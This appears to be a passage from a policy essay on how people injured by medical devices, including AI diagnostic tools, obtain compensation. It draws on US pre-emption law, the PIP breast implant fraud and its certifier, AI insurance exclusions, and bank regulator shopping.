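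DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant that could shed metal debris into the surrounding tissue. Many patients needed a second operation to replace it, and DePuy recalled it in August 2010. The ASR had reached American patients through 510(k) clearance, so their claims could go to juries. In March 2013 a Los Angeles jury awarded one patient about $8.3 million, and the next month a Chicago jury found for DePuy in another case. Johnson & Johnson announced a settlement that November.

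The table uses rounded figures from the time of the recalls and settlements.

| | Sprint Fidelis lead | ASR hip |
|---|---|---|
| Route to market | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
| Patients with the device, worldwide | About 268,000 | About 93,000 |
| Claims against the maker | Dismissed as pre-empted | Went to trial |
| Main US settlement | $268 million | About $2.5 billion |
| Claimants in the settlement | About 8,100 | About 8,000 |
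| Average per claimant, before legal fees | About $33,000 | About $310,000 |

The hip patients received roughly nine times as much each. Pre-emption probably explains some of that, because a company has little reason to pay generously for claims that a court has already thrown out, but two cases are too few to show how much. The ASR settlement was for people who had already had the implant removed, a serious injury that is easy to document. The harm from a faulty lead could range from death to worry about a wire that still worked. The two companies also faced different evidence, and Johnson & Johnson had learned from the ASR trials what a bad verdict might cost.

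The Fidelis patients received a settlement even though they had lost in court. Further appeals were possible, and members of Congress had proposed a bill to reverse the Riegel decision. A barred claim can keep some settlement value while the courts or Congress might still lift the bar.

### Which route AI devices take

The FDA has authorised most AI medical devices through 510(k) clearance, the route that leaves patients' claims open. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts more than 1,200 authorised devices, 96 per cent of them cleared this way. The yearly number of authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. A newer count appears in the title of an August 2026 article by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

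Kim regards the 96 per cent as a sign that regulation is failing, because similarity to an older device is weak evidence that a machine-learning model is safe. That seems right about preventing injuries, but the same figure is favourable for compensation. The tool that missed Ruth's tumour would most likely have had 510(k) clearance, so under the Lohr decision she could sue the developer over its design. Her main problem would be proving the defect. Premarket approval might have caught the fault and spared her the injury, but if the FDA had missed it, she would have lost her design claim.

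However, a claim about a cleared device can still be pre-empted. Sreekumar and Horton point out that special controls are more specific than the general rules in Lohr's case, and that some courts have found them specific enough to pre-empt. They cite *Papike v. Tambrands*, a 1997 appeals decision about tampons. Under this approach, a court looks at each aspect of the device separately. If the FDA set requirements for the label, a claim that the label should have included more information may fail while a claim about the design goes ahead.

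AI also makes it harder to tell what the FDA reviewed. A developer may retrain a model after it goes on sale, and the FDA has proposed letting developers submit a plan for such changes in advance. Suppose a developer with premarket approval retrains its model and a patient is then injured. If the retraining went beyond the approved plan, she may be able to show the breach of a federal requirement that a parallel claim needs. If it stayed within the plan, the developer can argue that the approval covers the new version too. Tschider thinks patients may be able to avoid pre-emption where the FDA reviewed the software separately from the machine, or where the algorithm has changed with use. Either way, there must be a record of which version was running when the patient was injured.

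### Dexcom: pre-emption reaches a De Novo device

The Supreme Court has never decided whether De Novo classification pre-empts injury claims. In July 2024 a federal district court in Louisiana applied pre-emption to a De Novo device in *Dickson v. Dexcom*, a case against a maker of glucose monitors. According to Johnson, the court held that federal law pre-empted some of the claims.

A reasonable argument supports that result. In Lohr's case, the FDA had only compared one lead with another. In a De Novo review, it considers the risks of a new kind of device and may write special controls for them, which looks more like the safety review in Riegel's case.

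Johnson gives the argument against letting special controls bar patients' claims. Special controls apply to a category of device, whereas the requirements of premarket approval apply to one product. Later devices that enter the category through 510(k) clearance must also meet the special controls, but current doctrine does not pre-empt claims against those devices. If special controls are enough to bar claims against the first device in a category, it is hard to see why they wouldn't bar claims against the later ones.

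That would matter a great deal for AI, because a few De Novo decisions could affect claims against a much larger number of cleared devices. A new AI tool has no older device to resemble, so De Novo is the obvious route if its risk is moderate, and later developers can then obtain clearance by comparison with it. Gerke and Simon discussed the Dexcom ruling in a 2025 *Science* article on the liability risks facing makers of medical AI. This wider effect is only a possibility for now, because a district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the one in Louisiana did not dispose of every kind of claim against every De Novo device.

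### Faster review with the same protection

Johnson's main subject is the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which speeds up the review of devices that promise better treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The FDA can accept more flexible studies of these devices and, for those on the premarket approval route, can let the maker gather some of the clinical data after sales begin. By June 2025 the FDA had admitted 1,176 devices to the programme and authorised 160 of them, including AI that assesses bone density from medical images.

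The Supreme Court justified pre-emption partly by the rigour of premarket approval. A breakthrough device may win approval with less evidence, yet Johnson expects its maker to get the same protection. The Riegel decision rested on the binding requirements that come with approval, which apply however much data the FDA reviewed. Congress did not address whether pre-emption covers these devices when it created the breakthrough programme, and no federal court has decided the question. Patients should still be able to bring claims over breakthrough devices cleared through 510(k).

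Seventeen of the 160 devices have had recalls. The most serious involved a Medtronic heart valve system whose delivery catheter had a part that could break during the procedure. The problem affected six patients and injured at least one, though not fatally. The system had premarket approval, so the Riegel decision would apply to a patient's suit over its design. Seventeen recalls mean little without a comparison group. Johnson cites one study with such a group, which found that devices the FDA approved after priority review, now a feature of the programme, had recalls more often and sooner than devices that went through the standard process.

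Johnson argues that lawmakers should not combine quick review with immunity, at least outside emergencies. Johnson recommends loosening pre-emption for breakthrough devices and supervising them more closely, especially if pre-emption stays as it is. Closer supervision could prevent some injuries, but only the change to pre-emption would help someone already injured.

### When a warning to the doctor is enough

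Even where pre-emption does not apply, state law may protect the maker from a claim that it failed to warn the patient. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, even if the patient never hears about the risk.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on generative AI and misdiagnosis, traces the rule to American drug cases and gives two reasons for it. A doctor can work out what a general warning means for a particular patient, and makers had no practical way to warn patients directly when courts developed the rule.

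The rule hurts a patient's chances less than pre-emption does. It applies only to warnings, so she can still claim that the device was badly designed or badly made. She may also be able to sue her doctor. The label given to Riegel's doctor said not to use the catheter in calcified arteries, and a doctor who ignores such a warning can be sued for malpractice. This provides limited redundancy, since the facts that clear the maker may help to prove the claim against the doctor.

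That depends on the doctor being able to use the warning, which is doubtful with generative AI. A language model can produce a fluent diagnosis and support it with evidence that doesn't exist. The article argues that a doctor working under normal conditions is less able than the developer to detect this, and so is a poor intermediary.

Suppose the developer of Ruth's tool had warned her hospital that the tool "may miss some tumours". A court might find that warning inadequate, because it doesn't help a radiologist decide which scans to check again. If the court accepted the warning, Ruth's warning claim against the developer would fail. The radiologist could then argue that every tool misses some tumours and that other specialists would have relied on this one too. If the jury agreed, Ruth would lose both claims, whereas the plaintiffs in the HeartWise case at least kept their claim against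 the physicians.

### The case for one federal standard

In *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026) defend the 1976 clause and want Congress to write a similar one for AI in health care. Their clause would be narrower than proposals to pre-empt state AI law in general, and would come with new FDA review pathways for AI.

Part of their case is that patients fared badly before 1976, when they were free to sue. The FDA could act only after a device had caused harm, and a government committee attributed 751 deaths and more than 10,000 injuries to devices over ten years. Lawsuits were slow and expensive, and some makers went bankrupt before paying their victims. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused infections, sterility and deaths. It led to more than 200,000 claims and the maker's bankruptcy, and most victims received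 about $750 to $2,000. Because compensation was so small, it's fair to count preventing injuries as a point in favour of a strong federal regulator.

State legislators introduced about 450 AI bills in 2024, and 113 became law. Thomason and colleagues also argue that different rules in each state raise costs, which small developers are less able to bear than large ones. Developers may avoid strict states, and patients there would then lose access to useful tools. Since a device is equally safe wherever it is sold, they see no reason for product standards to vary by state. They would still let states regulate how doctors use the devices.

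These arguments work better against state regulations than against injury claims. If California requires its own approval before a device goes on sale, the maker has to comply or leave the California market, but a maker that loses a jury trial there can pay the damages and go on selling the same device. The majority in Riegel's case thought this difference unimportant, because damages also put pressure on makers to change their designs, and juries in 50 states might push for different changes. That pressure does cost makers money, but they can spread the cost over everyone who buys the device, whereas a patient whose claim is barred bears her whole loss.

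Thomason and colleagues observe that the 1976 clause doesn't explicitly pre-empt tort claims. But the Supreme Court read it to bar many of them. If Congress copied the clause's wording into a law on medical AI, courts would probably read it the same way. A clause aimed at state AI statutes could therefore also bar patients' lawsuits unless Congress wrote in an exception.

Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter in Riegel's case, found it hard to believe that Congress would take away the claims of patients injured by approved devices without comment, when the 1976 law created no federal compensation to replace them. Congress had passed the law to protect patients after failures such as the Dalkon Shield. More than 500 Dalkon Shield lawsuits had been filed by early 1976, and Ginsburg found no sign that Congress meant to stop suits of that kind. The FDA had once shared her view. In 1997 its former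 chief counsel described FDA approval and state liability as separate layers of protection, but by 2008 the agency supported Medtronic.

Scalia answered that the clause's text does remove such claims. Justice Stevens accepted Ginsburg's account of the history but voted with the majority because of the text. The justices disagreed about what Congress had done, but nobody claimed that the patient had another way to recover from the maker of a device that met every federal requirement.

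The proposal for AI also lacks a compensation fund or a federal right to sue. Thomason and colleagues acknowledge that opaque algorithms already make it hard for injured patients to obtain compensation, and they want better monitoring of AI tools after sale. But a patient injured by an approved tool that worked as the FDA had allowed would have to prove that her doctor or hospital was at fault, or rely on her own insurance.

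## The PIP breast implants: many possible payers after the maker went bankrupt

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. No pre-emption rule stopped patients from suing PIP, but the company went into liquidation two weeks after inspectors discovered that it was using an unapproved gel. The women had to find someone else to pay, and some were still in court 13 years later.

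### How the fraud worked

PIP had approval to fill its implants with a medical gel from one supplier, NuSil. A criminal investigation found that PIP had used a different gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The substitute was industrial-grade silicone, and Medical Xpress (2017) reports that it was seven times cheaper than the medical grade.

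Doctors noticed that PIP implants ruptured unusually often. Inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

Jeanneaud (2013) puts the number of women affected at about 300,000 in 65 countries, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, puts it at up to 400,000. PIP exported about 80 per cent of its implants, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), so most of the victims lived outside France.

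In December 2013 a court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other executives of fraud, and sentenced Mas to four years in prison. The convictions brought the women little money, because none of the five could afford to compensate them, as the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

### What the certifier was supposed to do

In the European Union, makers of riskier medical devices hire a notified body to check their products against EU rules, rather than seeking approval from a central agency like the FDA. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to do these checks. If it finds that a product meets the rules, the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

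PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and certified the design of its gel implants in 2004. It carried out 13 inspections between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. TÜV announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the unapproved gel.

PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but left the NuSil purchases unchanged. Those records showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. Much of the litigation against TÜV was about whether its auditors should have noticed.

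### The insurer paid only for harm in France

PIP had liability insurance, as French law required. When several insurers turned PIP down, a public body, the Bureau central de tarification, ordered one of them, now part of Allianz, to cover it from 2005. The policy capped payouts and covered only harm that occurred in France. French law also let victims claim directly from the insurer, so they did not have to sue the bankrupt company first.

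Allianz asked a court in Toulon to annul the policy because PIP had deceived it. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court refused, but also rejected claims on the policy by PIP's foreign distributors. The newspaper's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015) reports that in early 2015 an appeal court made the insurer set up a compensation scheme. According to the newspaper, an appeal court also held that Allianz must compensate 29 of the 31 women who brought a case. The other two got nothing from Allianz because they had their operations in Italy and Canada.

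A German patient identified in court papers as RB challenged the territorial limit. She received PIP implants in Germany in 2006 and had them replaced in 2012. She sued her doctor, TÜV and Allianz, and a Frankfurt court dismissed all three claims in December 2016. On appeal, she argued that the limit breached the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality because it mostly hurt people who weren't French.

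The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against RB in *TUV Rheinland LGA Products and Allianz IARD* (2020). The EU's ban on nationality discrimination applies only to situations that EU law governs, and no EU rule required device makers to carry insurance, although notified bodies had to. The case also didn't involve EU free-movement rights, because RB had her operation in her own country, the insurer and PIP were both French, and the policy had not stopped anyone from selling the implants abroad. Two women with the same implant could therefore have very different claims, depending on where their surgeons operated.

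### Ten years of rulings on the certifier

TÜV was solvent, and women from any country could sue it, so it became the main target. Thousands of women, many from South America, joined proceedings in France. The table shows the main French rulings on their claims. Most of the sums are interim payments, which a court orders before assessing each person's full loss.

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV | Payment to each woman |
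|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable | €3,400, for about 1,700 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable | Women told to repay the money |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable | €3,000, for about 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned | None; retrial ordered |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | In TÜV's favour | None |
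| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable | €3,000, for 13,456 women |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable for part of the period | €3,000 or €6,000 |
| January 2023 | Toulon commercial court | Liable | €2,500, for about 7,000 women |
| February 2023 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable | €7,000 to more than €37,000, for 13 women |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault confirmed | Compensation partly sent back to appeal courts |

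TÜV paid the first group €5.8 million in all after an appeal court refused to suspend the 2013 ruling. In 2015 the same appeal court cleared TÜV, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the group had to give the money back. Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) reports that the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision three years later. According to the French government's answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it did so because the appeal court had not considered whether PIP's accounts would have shown TÜV that PIP was buying far too little NuSil gel for the implants it sold.

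The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence did consider the accounts when it heard the claims of a larger group. According to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon du 20 janvier* (2021), the court found that TÜV should have compared the gel purchases with the number of implants. It reasoned that the mismatch would have led to surprise inspections, which would have exposed the fraud.

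The same court rejected the claims of 6,205 women, nearly a third of the claimants, because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified. The missing records would probably have weakened their claims against any other defendant too, which makes this a common-cause failure. However, the Law Gazette reported that a London law firm was considering a group action against some of the lawyers who had handled the failed claims, which would give the women another possible route to compensation.

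In May 2023 the Cour de cassation settled that TÜV was at fault, but not from what date it was liable. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001. The Cour de cassation rejected that date because the fraud began in late 2002 and the missing purchases should have come to light at an audit in November 2004. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) had limited TÜV's liability to a period starting in September 2006, because it thought TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits before then. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023) rejected that date too, because the missing purchases were visible earlier.

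These dates can decide whether a woman gets paid. If she received her implants in 2003, TÜV can argue that even a careful auditor would not have caught the fraud in time to help her. If she received them in 2005, she could lose under the Paris court's date and win under a date based on the 2004 audit. The Cour de cassation sent the damages part of the Aix case to the appeal court in Lyon, and ruled on the certifier's liability again in January and June 2024. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite the 2024 decisions for the rule that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that could have revealed the defect.

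It is less clear how much the women will eventually receive. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the 13 women who won in February 2023 received an average of €16,555 each. That is more than five times the usual interim payment, and their lawyers expected the ruling to serve as a benchmark. In 2018 the victims' lawyer Olivier Aumaître had calculated a total of €6 billion, based on €15,000 for each of 400,000 women. Few testing companies could pay that, so if every victim claimed successfully, the certifier might run out of money too.

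### Why German patients lost

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came out. She sued TÜV in the German courts, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body such as TÜV has to do. The Court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) is the main EU authority on the question. A notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or read the maker's business records. But once there is evidence that a device may not meet the rules, it must take all the steps needed to find out. The Court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for a right to damages to each country's law.

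Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower court had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious. In a health insurer's suit in 2020, the Federal Court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients under German law, and sent that case back to a lower court.

French and German judges thus applied the same EU rule to the same inspections and reached opposite results. The main difference seems to be the evidence. The French courts that ruled against TÜV relied on what the criminal investigation had uncovered about PIP's purchases and on the auditors' statements that checking supplies was an early step in an audit. But TÜV's lawyer told the German dental news site ZWP online that the 2021 Paris judgment contradicted the Schmitt decision.

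Thousands of patients from other countries took advantage of the difference by claiming in France. This forum shopping helped people whose home courts might have given them nothing, but only if they heard about the French cases in time and found a lawyer who could add them to those cases.

### Clinics, health systems and public funds

Patients who had to prove carelessness were unlikely to win against their surgeons, who had no way of knowing what was inside a sealed, certified implant. RB argued that her doctor had not warned her enough about the risks of the operation and the implants, and she lost at first instance.

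British patients of private clinics had a better claim, because a business that supplies goods under a contract is generally liable if they are not of satisfactory quality, even if it was not careless. But the Harley Medical Group, a chain of cosmetic surgery clinics that had used PIP implants, was facing about 1,700 claims when it went into administration, a form of insolvency, in 2012. Having a second payer does little to help patients get compensation if the claims that bankrupted the first can also bankrupt the second.

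Health systems helped women sooner than the courts did, but mostly with surgery rather than money. France's public health insurance paid for removal, but it paid for new implants only if the originals had followed an illness such as breast cancer. According to Mediapart's *French court orders compensation for victims of faulty breast implants*, British health authorities at first saw no need for routine removal but later agreed to provide it. Free surgery spares a woman a large bill but doesn't compensate her for pain, anxiety or wages lost during recovery.

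France also has a public fund that advances money to crime victims when the offender doesn't pay the damages a criminal court has awarded. For larger awards it advances 30 per cent, up to €3,000. That maximum is about what TÜV had to pay each woman as a first instalment, and far less than what went to the women whose losses a court assessed in 2023.

### If an AI developer cannot pay

PIP's victims had at least five possible payers besides PIP. Victims did get money through these extra routes, which supports the case for redundancy, but TÜV's first interim payments came about four years after PIP collapsed, and the dispute over them lasted another nine years. The women who were paid mostly had a solvent defendant, a record of which implant they had, and a lawyer in the right country.

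Ruth could face a similar search for someone to pay if the developer of her hospital's tool were a start-up. The hospital would be her best alternative. In the EU, where notified bodies check many AI medical devices, she might also sue the certifier, but she would need to point to evidence that should have alerted it. For example, the developer might have told the certifier that radiologists had labelled its training scans, while its accounts showed no payments to any radiologist, which would resemble PIP's missing gel purchases. If the model simply performed worse than expected on some patients, the accounts would not show it.

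Under an EU regulation adopted in 2017, after the PIP scandal, notified bodies must now make surprise audits, makers must have enough financial cover for their potential liability, and patients must receive a card identifying their implant. With such a card, many of the 6,205 rejected claims could have succeeded. Patients get no such card for software that reads a scan, so Ruth would depend on the hospital's records to show which version it used.

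A small company is usually worth suing because it is insured, and some insurers have begun to withdraw that cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury or property damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for professional liability and some other policies that applies to any use, development or deployment of AI. An exclusion affects a victim only if the insurer adds it to the defendant's policy.

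Other insurers are willing to cover some AI losses. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than it should. But buying such a policy is optional, and the developers least able to pay a judgment may also be the least willing to pay the premium.

Ruth's tool flags tumours but doesn't generate text, so an exclusion limited to generative AI might not apply to it. If the tool also drafted the radiologist's report, the insurer would have a stronger argument for refusing to pay. Under the wider kind of exclusion, the insurer could refuse in both cases.

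In the earlier example, 20 patients each lost $100,000 because of a developer that had $1 million. If the developer also had $1 million of insurance that covered the harm, all 20 could recover in full. If the policy excluded AI harms, they would recover only $50,000 each from the developer. They could still claim against the hospital, but if its insurer had adopted the same standard exclusion, the hospital would have to pay out of its own funds. A large hospital could probably afford that, but a small clinic might fail, as the Harley Medical Group did.

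France forced a reluctant insurer to cover PIP, and French patients benefited. American states generally have no similar way to compel coverage for software developers. Most also do not let an injured person sue a liability insurer until she has won against the company it insures. Ruth might therefore spend years proving that the tool was defective before a court decides whether the developer's policy covers AI.

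## Banking: choosing one's regulator, and several authorities pursuing one bank

PIP chose and paid the certifier that checked its implants. An American bank can similarly choose its supervising agency when it opens, and can switch later if another agency will accept it.

### Why a bank has several supervisors

Since 1863, US commercial banks have been able to get a charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in 2011,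 enforces consumer law against the largest banks, whatever their charter.

Some of these agencies depend on fees from the banks they supervise. Such fees fund almost all of the OCC's budget, and most state departments charge them too, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for supervision (Rezende 2014, *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*). An agency that charges fees can therefore lose much of its revenue when one large bank leaves. New York's banking department lost 27 per cent of its revenue when J. P. Morgan Chase moved from a New York charter to a national one in 2004 (Rosen 2005, *Switching primary federal regulators*). In 1974 Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of a "competition for laxity" among agencies that want to keep their banks.

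Supporters of the system reply that a bank needs a way to leave an unreasonable supervisor. They also think state examiners know the local economy, while federal examiners have a broader view.

### Two supervisors grade the same bank

It is hard to test who is right by comparing banks under different supervisors, because banks choose their supervisors. If state-supervised banks get better grades, the state may be lenient or the banks may be safer.

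Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by studying state-chartered banks, where a 1994 law aimed at cutting red tape let federal and state examiners take turns. State examiners alternated with those from the FDIC or the Federal Reserve every year, or every 18 months at smaller banks. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, banks could not choose who came next, and federal examiners were not especially likely to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

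At each visit, the examiners graded the bank from 1 (little concern) to 5 (extreme concern). The grade covers capital, the quality of loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings. It affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether regulators approve its mergers. Agarwal and colleagues used the grades from 1996 to 2010. The rotation included only banks whose last grade was a 1 or 2, so the study covers disagreements over banks that had looked healthy.

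Federal and state examiners were supposed to apply the same rules, but federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they partly undid the federal grades. On average, a bank's grade got worse after a federal visit and better after a state one. The gap was widest for the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgement.

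Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns under federal examiners. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal visit, which suggests that they expected federal examiners to be stricter.

The link to failures is less certain. The gap between federal and state grades was larger in states where more banks failed. For individual banks, Agarwal and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap raised the likelihood of later severe distress by 40 per cent. They read the gap as a sign that lenient states were delaying corrective action. But the rotation assigned only examiners to banks, not states, so something else about the lenient states could explain part of the failures. In the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), they claim only that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

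State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high. This is understandable because a crackdown can lead to job losses and less lending, but weak banks most need attention at such times. States that spent more on training gave grades closer to the federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to be hired by them. States whose examiners often moved into finance were tougher.

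The start of the rotation provides the most useful evidence on overlap. Before it, both supervisors oversaw a state bank in every period, and afterwards they took turns. Agarwal and colleagues matched these banks with similar national banks and thrifts whose supervision had not changed. The rotating banks got better grades and reported fewer bad loans than their matches. If the tougher supervisor had set the standard while both were present, as the study assumes, then taking turns weakened it. A second supervisor working alongside the first can catch what the first missed, but if it instead takes over every other year, it can also reverse what the first did.

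When a bank fails, deposit insurance protects customers' savings up to a limit, but it doesn't cover damages. A customer whom the bank has cheated can be paid only after the depositors, from whatever is left.

### Countrywide moves to a friendlier agency

Until 2011, another federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), oversaw thrifts (savings and loans), which mostly lend for housing. It was funded by banks' fees and competed with other agencies to supervise large firms, as UPI (2008) reported.

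In November 2006 Countrywide, a large California mortgage lender, announced it would give up its national bank charter and become a thrift. The move would shift $88.9 billion of assets from OCC to OTS supervision, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). It would also end the Federal Reserve's supervision of the parent company. Countrywide said it wanted one main regulator, preferably one that focused on housing.

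Outsiders suggested two other reasons. Regulators had just issued guidelines on unconventional mortgages, and the industry expected the OTS to apply them gently. ProPublica, citing the Washington Post, later relayed a former Countrywide executive's example of the agency's leniency. The OCC and the Federal Reserve kept large banks' loan officers from helping to choose a home's appraiser, because a loan officer wants a valuation high enough for the loan to go through. The OTS had "a more liberal interpretation" of that restriction.

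The other suggested reason was pre-emption. The OTS had a stronger legal basis than the OCC for overriding state laws, and the Supreme Court was then considering the OCC's power to do so. If a state law against abusive lending did not apply to a thrift, a borrower could not use it to claim damages. Choosing a regulator could therefore affect which claims customers had, much as premarket approval does for medical devices. Borrowers could lose rights even if Countrywide cared more about saving money on supervision.

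The OTS approved the switch in March 2007, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007) reported. By late 2008 the government had seized three of the largest thrifts the OTS supervised, Washington Mutual, IndyMac and Downey. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed much of Washington Mutual's collapse on delayed action and inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over its supervision of federal thrifts on 21 July 2011 (OCC, 2011). The Federal Reserve and the FDIC took over its other duties. The act also reduced thrifts' protection from state law to the level national banks have.

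Countrywide avoided seizure because Bank of America bought it in 2008, which left borrowers with a solvent company to pursue. In 2011 Bank of America agreed to pay $335 million, an average of under $1,700 per borrower, to settle a Justice Department case over Countrywide's treatment of more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers. The department alleged that between 2004 and 2008 Countrywide had charged them more than similar white borrowers or steered them into worse loans. That period began well before Countrywide joined the OTS, so the agency's leniency can't explain all of the alleged conduct.

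### Evidence that choice can be harmless

Many banks switch regulators for more ordinary reasons than Countrywide did. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of main federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. A third of them came with a merger, when two banks with different regulators had to choose one.

Rosen tested whether letting banks switch regulators led to a race to the bottom. If regulators attracted banks by tolerating risk, banks that switched should have failed more often, without earning enough extra to justify the risk. Of the banks that switched, 1.46 per cent failed within five years. A model based on their accounts at the time of the switch had predicted 1.82 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among banks that switched from 1992 onwards, return on assets rose by about 0.2 percentage points within five years, roughly a fifth of its earlier level. Switches before 1992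 had little effect on returns.

Rosen's explanation is that regulators specialise. A bank with a new strategy may need a supervisor who understands it. Some examiners also prefer a "quiet life" and discourage anything new, because they will be blamed if it fails and get no credit if it works. With several regulators to choose from, banks can avoid such examiners.

Rezende's findings are less reassuring. Among national banks with a grade of 3, about one third of those that kept their charter got a better grade at their next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched to a state charter. That comparison alone proves little, because regulators are supposed to turn away applicants that worry them, and the banks they accept may already be improving. Rezende therefore used differences in supervisory fees, which lead some banks to switch for reasons unrelated to their health. Switching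 still improved grades, whether banks moved from a national to a state charter or the reverse. Among banks with the same grade, those that had switched failed more often.

Colonial Bank shows how a bank might choose its regulator. It held a state charter, switched in 2003 to a national charter supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and returned to a state charter in 2008, when the OCC was preparing to downgrade it. The bank failed in 2009.

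The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rosen asked whether banks that switched became more likely to fail than their own accounts had predicted, while Rezende asked whether their new supervisors graded them too generously. A bank can be as risky as before and still get a better grade than it deserves from a new supervisor. Rosen's data also stop in 2004, before the crisis in which lax supervision would have mattered most. Together, the studies suggest that most switches are harmless but that supervisors grade new arrivals too generously, which is bad for customers in the few cases where the old supervisor was about to act.

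Overlap also burdens firms. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova measured how often several federal agencies oversee the same issue, across the whole economy. They used software to sort the rules and notices published from 1994 to 2019 in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, into 100 topics. They then estimated each company's exposure to those topics. A company scores high if several agencies write about the topics that matter to its business, and low if each of those topics has only one agency.

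Companies facing more fragmented regulation had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fragmentation also kept new firms out and pushed small ones to leave. Duplicated rules explained some of these effects, but inconsistent rules explained more. The findings don't measure what injured customers received, though fragmentation could still affect compensation, since a small firm that closes can't pay damages. They also suggest that overlapping agencies burden companies less when they apply the same rule than when they disagree.

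### Wells Fargo: large penalties and small refunds

Several authorities pursued Wells Fargo after employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's consultants identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications from 2011 to 2015 that customers might not have authorised. The bank fired about 5,300 employees over such practices.

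The Los Angeles city attorney, who has no role in supervising banks, acted against the bank before its closest supervisor, the OCC, did. In a 2017 review of its own performance, the OCC found that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales incentives in early 2010 and had failed to follow them up properly. The Los Angeles Times exposed the practices in December 2013, and the city attorney sued in May 2015 under California's consumer law. The consumer bureau and the OCC joined the city in a settlement in September 2016.

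This is good evidence that redundancy helps, and that the enforcers need to differ from one another for it to help. The OCC had inspectors inside the bank and years of complaints, while the city had a newspaper article, complaints from residents and no long relationship with the bank.

The table follows the money from the main cases about the accounts.

| Year | Who brought the case | Amount | Who received it |
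|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Consumer bureau | $100 million penalty | The bureau's victims' fund |
| 2016 | OCC | $35 million penalty | US Treasury |
| 2016 | Los Angeles | $50 million penalty | City and county |
| 2016 | Consumer bureau, as refunds | At least $2.5 million expected | Customers |
| 2018 | Customers' class action | $142 million | Customers, after legal fees and costs |
| 2018 | Shareholders' class action | $480 million | Shareholders, after legal fees and costs |
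| 2018 | All 50 states and the District of Columbia | $575 million | The states and the District |
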